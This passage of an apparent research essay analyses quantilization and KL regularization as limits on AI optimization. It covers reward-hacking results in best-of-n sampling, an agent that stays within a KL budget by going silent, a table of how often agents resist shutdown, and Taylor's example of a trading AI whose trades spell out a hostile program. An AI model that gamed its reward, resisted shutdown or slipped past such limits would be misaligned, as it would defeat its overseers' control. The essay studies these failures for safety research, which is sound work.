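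The demonstrations were 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 recorded games of pinball. To build a q-quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The values of q ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs each. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

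The reinforcement learners all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than these agents in all three games.

The quantilizers did less well against the imitator than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, and those with larger q did about as well as it did. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the maximizer baselines.

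The results are nearly the reverse of what the theory would suggest. The cost bound applies only in pinball, where the hidden effect is never positive. In the other two games the hidden effect is unbounded in both directions, and Carey proves that imitation is then the only policy with any guarantee. Hopper went well because the runs with the most forward lean were in fact better.

The experiment tests an imitator of a quantilizer, so its results include imitation error. Carey points out that the agent sees only samples from the base distribution and only approximates the quantilizer. Data must also have been scarce, because the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little for a deep network that learns from images.

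### Reward hacking at sampling time

Recent studies of best-of-n have far more data, since a language model can produce thousands of answers to one prompt. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) is partly by the researchers behind χPO and makes the same assumption, that the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is ε². It proves that drawing more samples makes the batch more likely to contain a good answer, but the damage from errors in the score can grow as ε√n. Even with the best possible n, the shortfall in true reward can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best method's shortfall is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001 when ε is 0.001.

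Their alternative is to sample from the policy with a chi-squared penalty. The program estimates a cutoff from one batch, then accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Extra samples only approximate the same target policy more closely, so the method doesn't optimize harder as computing gets cheaper. A quantilizer has this property too. In the trading example, going from 100 samples to 1,000 at q = 0.1 leaves its expected cost at 10, whereas best-of-1,000 has an expected cost of 632. Huang and colleagues also note that the number of draws needed for rejection sampling from a KL-regularized policy can grow exponentially with 1/β.

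Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the chi-squared method on mathematics and science questions, using up to 8,192 samples. With the small model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n finished 5.6% below the model's ordinary accuracy, while the chi-squared method finished 0.9% above it. With the strongest reward model, both gained about 13%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong questions favor best-of-n. For these questions, as with other pass-or-fail rewards, the ideal policy is a quantilizer that ranks answers by the true reward.

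Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. This is too general. If plans B and D in the trading example have a true reward of 1, and A and C have a true reward of 0, the expected true reward is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3 and 0.05 at n = 45, and it approaches 1 for very large n, so it changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy's percentile rises, which is roughly the situation that Goodhart's law describes.

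One experiment used a proxy that was accurate except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. It compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which picks an answer from the batch at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. With the best setting, soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onward. Finding that setting requires a sample of true rewards, so a developer who can do it knows more about the proxy's errors than a quantilizer's designer does.

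Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that staying close to the reference policy penalizes good unusual answers as much as bad ones. The same objection applies to quantilization. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor. On grade-school mathematics, plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples, while the adjusted score peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On a set of varied reasoning problems, best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7% and the adjusted score from 18.5% to 11.0%. Picking the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 22.1% at 512 samples on those problems, so using the reward model lowered accuracy. The method also assumes that errors are unusual enough for the network to predict poorly, an assumption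 the density-ratio cap doesn't make.

The effect was milder in a robotics experiment. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot chose among candidate movements using a physics simulator with deliberate errors. Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. Safe completion did fall in some groups of tasks, which the researchers selected because they showed more reward hacking. In one group, it fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75.

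They also tried a rule that discards every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe. On the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements that got past this rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter that relies on the simulator's predictions could have caught these movements, because the simulator predicted they were safe. The cap on density ratios grows fifteenfold between 5 and 75 candidates, so the number of unsafe movements rose much more slowly than the worst case allows.

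These four studies compare best-of-n with softened or penalized versions of it, but none tests a rule that picks uniformly from the top fraction of answers, as a quantilizer does. Such a test could be run on the dataset Khalaf and colleagues used, which has 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all with gold scores. Averaging the gold scores of each prompt's top tenth of answers by proxy score would give the 0.1-quantilizer's true reward almost exactly, without generating any new text.

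## When the assumptions behind the cost bound fail

The cost bound is a theorem, but its assumptions may not hold. The simplest assumption is that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm. If the base distribution consists of careful human attempts at a task, and one in 20 ends in disaster, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause a disaster half the time. A KL limit can allow even more disasters, since a policy with a divergence of one nat could cause one 55% of the time, compared with at most 14% for a quantilizer with the same divergence.

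### Effects for good and ill

Taylor worried that the base cost might be high even for people who seem harmless. Ordinary acts can set off long chains of events that end very well or very badly, and a superintelligent agent might be able to predict which. Taylor suggested defining an action's hidden cost as how much worse it is than doing nothing, or zero if it is better. Under that definition, harms raise the base cost even when equally large benefits accompany them.

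For example, suppose that half of a trader's plans eventually do a million units of good and the other half do a million units of harm. The trader does no harm on balance, but the base cost is 500,000. A quantilizer also does no harm on balance if its proxy utility is unrelated to these effects. But if its ranking slightly favors the harmful plans, so that it chooses one 50.1% of the time, the expected net loss is 2,000, far more than any profit in the trading example. KL regularization does not prevent this, because moving from 50% to 50.1% requires a divergence of only two millionths of a nat.

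MIRI acknowledged this as an open problem when it announced Taylor's paper, and mentioned a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain. This might let a designer bound direct harm to the market while ignoring the distant consequences of each trade, though those consequences would still occur.

Carey studies the general case, in which an action's hidden effect can be good or bad and the designer knows only that its average under γ is at least −k. Then no policy except imitation has any guarantee. Suppose plan A in the trading example has a hidden benefit of 2X and plan C has a hidden cost of X/0.099. These contribute X and −X to the average under γ, so they cancel. The 0.1-quantilizer never takes plan A and takes plan C ten times as often as the trader, so it loses 10X on average. The KL-regularized agent with β = 10 stays very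 close to the trader and loses only about X/3. X can be arbitrarily large, so neither loss is bounded. The same construction works against every policy other than γ, because any such policy takes some plan more often than the trader does and another less often.

A bound returns if the designer can cap the hidden benefits. Suppose that no plan has a hidden benefit above G. The amount by which a plan's hidden effect falls short of G is then a non-negative cost, and its average under γ is at most k + G. Applying Taylor's bound to this cost gives

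expected hidden loss ≤ (k + G)/q − G.

With k = 1, G = 10 and q = 0.1, the limit is 100, compared with 10 when there are no hidden benefits. The quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any policy in this case.

A quantilizer loses its advantage over maximizers and imitators if the designer can cap the harm of each plan at some amount L but can't cap the benefits. A maximizer then guarantees the highest available proxy utility minus L, and an imitator guarantees the average proxy utility minus k. Carey proves that no other policy guarantees more than the better of these two, because the unlimited benefits might all belong to the plan that the agent neglects most. Averaged over the base distribution, those benefits could offset the maximum harm from every other plan.

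KL regularization has one advantage when effects can have either sign. Its inequality, which uses the average of exp(c/β) under γ, still holds because it doesn't require c to be non-negative. (The bound based on the standard deviation of c also still holds.) But the designer has to know how widely the effects vary. For the trader whose plans do a million units of good or harm, β must be about 5 × 10¹¹ to keep the constant term in the inequality under 1, and an agent with that β just imitates the trader.

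### Learning the base distribution from people

In practice, the base distribution is a model trained to predict people, because nobody has a list of everything a careful human might do, with probabilities. Such a model assigns some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent optimizing a flawed reward will exploit that probability.

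Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose the trader would never choose plan D, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. Training penalizes the divergence of the trader from the model, which is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the trader. The cost bound has the same problem because it multiplies the model's average hidden cost, which is 1, rather than the trader's, which is 0.

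Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result about Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the demonstrator and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length.

For any hypothesis about the demonstrator and any event that has never happened before, there is a variant of the hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts near-perfect pursuit of the agent's utility function. If the variant's program is n bits longer, it starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ times the original's weight. The data can't reduce that fraction before the event, because both hypotheses have made the same predictions. Once the event occurs, the predictor therefore assigns at least about 2⁻ⁿ of its probability to near-perfect pursuit of the utility function. An agent that then does exactly this has a KL divergence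 of at most about n bits from the predictor, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way.

The number n depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the utility function. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also wait for the event without using any of its KL budget, by imitating the predictor until then.

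Their proof limits the density ratio as well as the KL divergence, so a quantilizer isn't immune. No sequence of actions is more than 2ⁿ times as likely under this agent as under the predictor, and a cap of 1/q therefore permits the whole strategy once q is as small as 2⁻ⁿ. For larger q, the two rules differ a great deal. Suppose the predictor gives the strategy a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million:

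- An agent with a KL limit of 10 nats can follow the strategy 76% of the time.
- A quantilizer with the same divergence, choosing among whole sequences of actions, follows it at most 2.1% of the time.
- A 0.1-quantilizer follows it at most about once in 100,000 times.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, as the base policy, with no reinforcement learning applied to it. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral. The agent was rewarded for positive replies from the student, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. With a fixed penalty per token, the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation.

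With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

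A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats would have a q of about 1/22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from real human behavior while staying within 10 nats of the model. They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget. This halved the divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, so a developer who watched only the divergence per token would miss the problem.

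The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple, unhumanlike behavior while keeping a small KL divergence from a predictor. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that near-maximal reward is itself simple to pursue. A silent teacher is also much less serious than the loss of control that worries them. Language models aren't Solomonoff inductors either, but Cohen and colleagues argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful and open-minded prediction, so a failure there is a reason to be wary as real predictors become more careful and open-minded.

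Another possible reply is to treat the model itself, instead of the demonstrators, as γ and measure the harm it does. A developer can do this for ordinary situations by sampling the model's behavior and having people check it, but not for a situation that has never occurred, which is when the agent in the theorem changes its behavior.

(An extremely accurate predictor has the opposite problem. If it is 99.9% sure what the human will do, a 0.1-quantilizer does the same thing at least 99% of the time, and there is little point in quantilizing.)

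Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of well-supported hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The designer can make the set as likely as desired to include the true hypothesis by keeping more hypotheses, but the imitator then asks for help more often.

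This would also restore the quantilizer's guarantee. If the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, it also makes none more than 1/q times as likely as the demonstrator does, so the cost bound applies to the demonstrator's own average cost. In a single decision, the quantilizer also wouldn't need help if the imitator's probabilities summed to at least q. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute such an imitator. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

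### Uniform base distributions and power

A designer with no information about people might give every outcome the same base probability. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that quantilizers with this base distribution tend to seek power, meaning they move toward situations that keep many outcomes open.

Their introductory example is the game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome requires going right. A maximizer therefore avoids the ghost for two-thirds of these utility functions, simply because more outcomes are on the right.

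The theorem extends this count to many other rules. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any utility function make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. This holds for satisficers that choose uniformly among acceptable outcomes, for best-of-n with uniform draws, and for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. It also holds for KL-regularized control with a uniform base distribution, which chooses outcomes with probabilities proportional to exp(U/β).

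The proof relies on symmetry. If the agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, then swapping the utilities of two options also swaps how likely the agent is to choose them. An informative base distribution breaks this symmetry because it assigns probabilities to the options themselves, and those probabilities don't change when the utilities are swapped.

Suppose an agent can either accept being shut down or resist and then reach outcome X or outcome Y. People in its position accept 98% of the time, resist and reach X 1% of the time, and resist and reach Y 1% of the time. The table shows how often three agents resist. Each row also applies with X and Y swapped.

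| Utility of accepting, X, Y | Uniform 1/3-quantilizer | 0.1-quantilizer based on people | KL-regularized, based on people, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 10% | 60% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 20% | 99.6% |

The quantilizer based on people accepts shutdown at least 80% of the time for every order of the utilities, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for it. The KL-regularized agent has the same informative base distribution, but it still favors resisting in four of the six orders, because with β = 1 the exponential factor outweighs a base probability of 1%.

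This doesn't show that an informative base distribution prevents power-seeking. A 20% chance of resisting shutdown is alarming, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer would always resist in the last row. As with delegation to a maximizer, the protection depends on how rarely people take the action, and people often seek power. The protection also has a drawback. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more capable algorithms are generally easier to redirect from one outcome to another by changing the utility function. An agent that mostly accepts shutdown regardless of its utility function is also hard to direct toward any outcome people rarely produce.

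### Many decisions in a row

The cost bound covers one decision. An agent that makes many decisions can quantilize each one separately or quantilize once over plans that cover all of them. Taylor showed that these are very different policies.

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game at 12.5% picks both numbers uniformly from 0.875 to 1. These pairs fill a square with an area of 1/64, so each is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes the two games together at 12.5% picks uniformly among all pairs that sum to at least 1.5. These pairs fill a triangle with an area of 1/8, so each is only 8 times as likely as under the base distribution.

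If all the hidden cost lies in the small square, the first agent has 64 times the base cost and the second has 8 times. The first agent earns more on average, 1.875 against 1.667. To reduce its multiplier to 8 while quantilizing each game separately, a designer would need a q of about 0.35 in each, which would lower the agent's average earnings to 1.646.

The gap widens with the number of decisions, because the density ratios of independent decisions multiply. With 100 such games, the options are:

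| Policy | Multiplier on base cost | Average earned per game |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 0.977 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Quantilize the whole series, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.95 |

If a designer limits the multiplier to 10 for the whole series, even the best policy earns only about 10% more than imitation.

KL divergence adds over decisions instead of multiplying, mostly because its definition uses a logarithm. Quantilizing 100 games at 10% gives a total divergence of 100 × 2.30 = 230 nats, and e²³⁰ is about 10¹⁰⁰, the same as multiplying a factor of 10 per game over 100 games. For other policies, the total divergence can be small even when some sequences of decisions become far more likely. The trading agent that picks plan D one time in a hundred has a divergence of 0.014 nats per decision, or 1.4 nats over 100 decisions,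 but it is 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the trader to pick plan D every time.

One solution is to assume that the hidden cost of a series is the sum of the hidden costs of its decisions. Each decision's expected cost is at most 1/q times its base cost, so the same multiplier applies to the whole series. An agent that quantilizes all 100 games at 10% then has a multiplier of 10.

Taylor gave an example of why that assumption can be dangerous. Every minute, a stock-trading AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution chooses between the two by a fair coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the computer will launch it. Each trade is harmless on its own, and none is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. A designer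 who assumed that the harms of individual trades add up would conclude that this AI is at most twice as harmful as trading by coin flip.

The whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, so any sensible cap on this ratio for whole sequences rules it out. A KL limit on the whole sequence also works fairly well. Trading this way uses about 693,000 nats, so an agent limited to 10 nats in total could do it in at most about one sequence in 70,000. However, a limit of 0.7 nats per trade would allow it every time.

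Taylor pointed out that an agent that quantilized each trade independently would not write this program, because it would rank only individual trades. The example is an argument against assuming that costs are additive, because that assumption also permits policies that coordinate their trades. Taylor left open whether some intermediate assumption would allow independent quantilization but forbid the program.

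### Repeated resets of the base distribution

Density ratios also multiply when a developer trains a model in rounds and makes each newly trained policy the reference for the next round. In the Bayesian terms of Korbak and colleagues, the developer is updating on the same evidence in every round.

In the trading example, one round with β = 2 makes plan D 53 times as likely, and a second makes it another 13 times as likely, so the two rounds together make it 694 times as likely. A designer who knows the largest ratio in each round can therefore bound the total.

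KL divergences have no such rule. The two rounds have divergences of 0.30 and 1.49 nats, which sum to 1.79, but the final policy is 4.39 nats from the trader. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies can be infinite even when the divergence between each of them and an intermediate policy is small.

A fixed KL budget for each round makes this worse. With a budget of one nat, the first round can raise an event's probability from a base of one in a million to 9.5%. A second round with the same budget can raise it to 68%, which puts the policy nearly 9 nats from the original. Two rounds of quantilization with a divergence of one nat each would raise the event's probability to at most 7.4 in a million.

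### Kosoy's quantilal control

In most long tasks, one decision changes the situation the agent faces next, so a designer can't treat the decisions as separate games. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version of quantilization for this case. It has a finite number of states, each with a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. Penalties are summed over time, with later ones counting for less, and the designer knows only that the expected total is at most k under a trusted reference policy.

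Let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, discounted in the same way, and let d₀(s) be the share under the reference policy. Taylor's argument about an adversary then applies to states instead of actions. The true value that a policy can guarantee is

Σ d(s) R(s) − k × (largest value of d(s)/d₀(s)),

where R(s) is the reward in state s. Kosoy calls a policy that maximizes this quantity quantilal.

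Suppose a market crash requires three risky steps in a row, and the reference policy takes each with probability 0.1. The reference policy then causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that quantilized each step at 10% could cause one every time, although no step would have a density ratio above 10. Kosoy's formula penalizes the agent for the ratio of roughly 1,000 on the crash state. This penalty doesn't keep growing with the number of decisions, whereas it does when a designer caps the ratio on whole sequences.

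The agent can't always sample from the top fraction of states, because its actions may not be able to produce that distribution. But Kosoy proved that an agent can compute a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. If rewards lose a constant fraction of their weight with each step, the agent can choose each action based only on its current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may need to randomize.

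A KL penalty on shares of time, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues tested, also accounts for where actions lead. But like other KL penalties, it allows a large increase in something very rare, in this case the time spent in a rare state.

Kosoy's result assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the state, and that the penalty depends only on the state. Taylor's stock-trading example shows how demanding the second assumption is. A penalty on states can represent the harm only if the state includes the file on the other computer, but then there are more than 2^1,000,000 states, far too many for any algorithm that has to list them.

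## Whether the safety guarantee was already known

MIRI's announcement credits Taylor with two theorems: the cost bound, and the proof that no policy with the same bound gets more proxy utility than a quantilizer. A skeptic can accept both theorems and still deny that they were new. The argument runs as follows:

1. Once no density ratio exceeds 1/q, the cost bound follows in one line.
2. Mathematicians knew the best policy under such a cap long before 2015.
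3. Applying known mathematics to hidden harm is not a theoretical advance.
4. Therefore quantilization adds nothing.

The safety guarantee does have a one-line proof. Taylor's converse, that a policy exceeding the cap anywhere violates the bound for some hidden cost, takes perhaps three more lines. But the length of a proof is a poor measure of a result's value. Statisticians constantly use Markov's inequality, which also has a one-line proof. The skeptic's case therefore depends on how close the older results come to Taylor's, and on whether a new use of them can count as theory.

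### The mean of the worst outcomes

Finance has the closest match. A bank can describe its risk by averaging its losses over the worst 5% of outcomes in its model. Textbooks call this average expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), though "tail mean" is plainer, and the Basel III banking rules use it as their reference measure of market risk. For a loss Z, a level q and a model γ of what may happen, the tail mean is

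the maximum of Σ P(a) Z(a) over all P with P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a.

Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, prove this using only basic properties of quantiles. With finitely many outcomes, the maximizing P gives the worst outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Taylor's optimality proof is the same argument with the best outcomes in place of the worst.

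In the trading example, the best tenth of γ has a mean profit of 4.06, and the best hundredth has a mean of (0.001 × 10 + 0.009 × 4)/0.01 = 4.60. These equal the expected proxy utilities of the 0.1-quantilizer and the 0.01-quantilizer. The formula for the average in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* includes the same correction as Taylor's rule for a plan that lies partly inside the top fraction. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the measure to models built from a finite list of scenarios, where this correction is often needed.

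The idea predates Taylor's post on the cost bound by more than a decade. Herdegen and Munari trace it to a 1999 paper on risk measures by Philippe Artzner and colleagues. Freddy Delbaen proved a version in a preprint from March 2000, and a 2002 textbook by Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied has what seems to be the first complete proof, for bounded losses. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* derived the set of capped distributions again in February 2015. Taylor's post appeared on September 28 of that year, according to LessWrong.

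The cost bound itself also follows from the finance literature. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a second formula for the tail mean. It is the smallest value, over all numbers w, of

w + (1/q) × (average under γ of the amount by which Z exceeds w).

The tail mean is the smallest value over all w, so every choice of w gives an upper bound on it. If the hidden cost Z is never negative, w = 0 gives k/q, which is Taylor's bound. If an action can also have a hidden benefit of up to G, w = −G gives (k + G)/q − G, the bound Carey proved in 2019.

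The tail mean can give a tighter bound than Taylor's when the designer knows a little more about the costs. Suppose the designer knows that half of γ's outputs have a hidden cost of 2 and the rest have none, but doesn't know which half. The average cost under γ is 1, so Taylor's bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 10. The tail mean is only 2, because every output in the worst tenth of γ has a cost of 2.

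### Who picks the distribution

Finance and quantilization use the same formula for opposite purposes. In finance, a risk manager knows the loss and imagines an adversary who picks P to make it as bad as the cap allows. A quantilizer picks P itself to maximize its score under the cap, and the adversary controls only the harm that the score doesn't measure.

*Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) studies the optimistic version, modeling people who expect the average of their best outcomes. A trader who thought this way about the best tenth of outcomes would expect a profit of 4.06 from following γ. A quantilizer earns that profit on average because it discards the other outcomes. In the paper's model, though, the distortion affects the person's beliefs about outcomes, and there is no separate harm to bound.

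The difference matters in practice because guarding against a known loss does not protect against an unknown one. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, design agents that minimize the tail mean of their costs. If such an agent traded stocks and its only cost was lost profit, it would take plan D every time, because plan D's profit is certain and higher than that of the other plans. An agent with diminishing marginal utility, which values each extra unit of profit less, would do the same. In the exchange on Forethought's newsletter, the researcher working on risk-averse AIs pointed out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Quantilization in general is not, because a quantilizer deliberately mixes better and worse actions.

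Chow and colleagues prove something close to Taylor's second account, in which an adversary chooses the errors. In their theorem, the adversary alters the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the product of its changes along any path can't exceed a budget η. The worst expected cost is then the tail mean at level 1/η. With a budget of 1,000, the adversary could make each of three failures in a row ten times as likely, or make one of them 1,000 times as likely, but it couldn't make all three 1,000 times as likely. Taylor's cap on a whole series of decisions has the same multiplicative structure. But the adversary in Chow and colleagues' theorem exploits errors in the agent's model of the world, and the agent is right about how bad each outcome would be.

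### Filling the best plans first

The greedy procedure behind both results is much older. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson studied how best to decide between two explanations of some data when the probability of wrongly rejecting the first can be at most q. By their lemma, the best test ranks the possible data by the ratio of their probability under the second explanation to their probability under the first. It rejects the first explanation for the data with the highest ratios, going down the ranking until the probability of wrongful rejection reaches q. At the boundary, the test may have to reject at random.

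This becomes quantilization if the first explanation is that a plan came from γ and "reject" means "keep the plan". The test then keeps a fraction q of the plans γ produces. The second explanation is that the plan came from a distribution proportional to γ(a) × U(a), with a constant added to every score if some are negative. The ratio of the second probability to the first is then proportional to U, so the best test keeps the highest-scoring plans. With q = 0.01, it always keeps plan D and keeps plan C one time in 11, so 10% of the kept plans are D and 90% are C, the same as the 0.01-quantilizer's choices.

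Herdegen and Munari report that Föllmer and Schied used this type of argument in their 2002 proof, so financial mathematicians already knew about the connection. The skeptic is right that the best policy under a cap was already known.

But Neyman and Pearson took q as given, and in finance a regulator or a bank chooses it. Taylor derived the cap from what the designer doesn't know about the hidden cost, and only then used the greedy procedure.

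### Unknown errors and unknown harms

Researchers in at least two fields had already used a cap on density ratios to control a loss that nobody could observe.

In reinforcement learning, a learner often trains on one distribution of situations and is judged on another. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford showed how to bound how much worse its policy is than the best policy. If no change of action would improve the learner's policy by more than a small amount, averaged over the training situations, the shortfall is at most that amount multiplied by two factors. One depends on the length of the task, and the other is the largest ratio of how often a situation occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the training distribution. From 2003 onward, Rémi Munos derived related bounds for errors in a learner's estimates of value.

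These bounds use the same step as Taylor's. The possible improvement in each situation is never negative, the learner doesn't know where it is large, and only its average under a reference distribution is small. But the ratio here depends on the environment and the best policy, so a theorist assumes it is finite, and the agent doesn't cap it through its own policy. More data can also reduce the error here, whereas more data about profits would never reveal plan D's hidden cost.

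Differential privacy is an even closer precedent for bounding unknown harm. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006 for organizations that publish statistics about private records. In its pure form, adding or removing one person's record makes no possible publication more than e^ε times as likely, so the person's expected harm from the publication rises by at most a factor of e^ε. This holds for any harm, such as a higher insurance premium or a lost job, and nobody has to list or estimate the possible harms. Dwork and Aaron Roth explain the definition in almost these terms in their 2014 textbook, using an arbitrary non-negative function of future events. With ε = ln 10, the factor is 10, as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

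The idea of bounding an unspecified harm by capping a probability ratio was in print a year before Taylor's post. But a privacy guarantee compares two runs of the same program on slightly different data, while Taylor compares an optimizing agent with people whose behavior the designer trusts.

The privacy literature also has an exponential formula, the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It chooses outputs with probabilities that start from a base distribution and rise exponentially with a score. It satisfies the cap because one person's record can change any score only slightly. A KL-regularized agent can likewise have a useful cap if its scores stay within a narrow range. A looser form of differential privacy exempts a small amount of probability from the cap. Like a KL limit, it doesn't guarantee against unlimited harm.

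Smoothed analysis is less closely related. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2001 to explain why some algorithms are fast in practice even though certain inputs make them extremely slow. In later versions, an adversary chooses the distribution of inputs, but no input may have a probability density above a cap. If the cap is ten times the uniform density, the algorithm's average running time is at most ten times its average on uniform inputs. Unlike in quantilization, an adversary picks the distribution, and anyone can measure the loss by running the algorithm.

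### Sampling from the top fraction

Engineers had also been selecting the top fraction of a sample for years, without considering hidden harm. The cross-entropy method, which dates from the 1990s, searches for good solutions by drawing a batch of proposals, keeping a top percentage, fitting a new distribution to those, and repeating. Each round is roughly a quantilizer based on the previous round's distribution. Ten rounds that each keep the top tenth could multiply a density ratio by up to 10¹⁰, so the method as a whole has no useful bound on expected harm.

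Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, found that the cross-entropy method, which keeps the top-scoring percentage of proposals, doesn't maximize the expected score when scores are noisy. This problem also affects quantilizers. Suppose half the proposals are a safe plan that always scores 1, and the other half are a gamble that scores 10 one time in ten and −100 otherwise. The top 5% of scores all come from lucky gambles, so after one round the method proposes only gambles, whose average score is −89.

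Taylor's definition avoids this by ranking actions by expected utility, so a lucky result doesn't raise an action's rank. Luck can raise the rank if a developer ranks recorded results, as Carey did with human play. The cost bound holds either way, because keeping a plan for its lucky result still can't make it more than 1/q times as likely. But ranking recorded results may give the agent less expected proxy utility than imitating people would. Goschin and colleagues propose a variant of the cross-entropy method that optimizes the expected score.

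Carey also reports that a group working on robot planning independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017. In their system, the proxy is a plan's performance as predicted by a learned model of the world, and the errors are mistakes in that model. The group didn't analyze in much detail why it worked.

The older results and Taylor's compare as follows:

| Result | Date | Who picks the distribution | What is known about the loss |
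|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson lemma | 1933 | A statistician | Both explanations are fully specified |
| Cross-entropy method | 1990s | The searcher | The score is the real aim |
| Tail mean as a maximum | 1999–2002 | An imagined adversary | The loss is known |
| Smoothed analysis | 2001 | An adversary | Anyone can measure the running time |
| Ratio bounds in reinforcement learning | 2002–2003 | The best policy and the environment fix the ratio | Unknown error with a small average |
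| Pure differential privacy | 2006 | The designer of the publishing program | Unspecified harm |
| Quantilization | 2015 | The agent, using a proxy utility | Unknown harm with a known average under γ |

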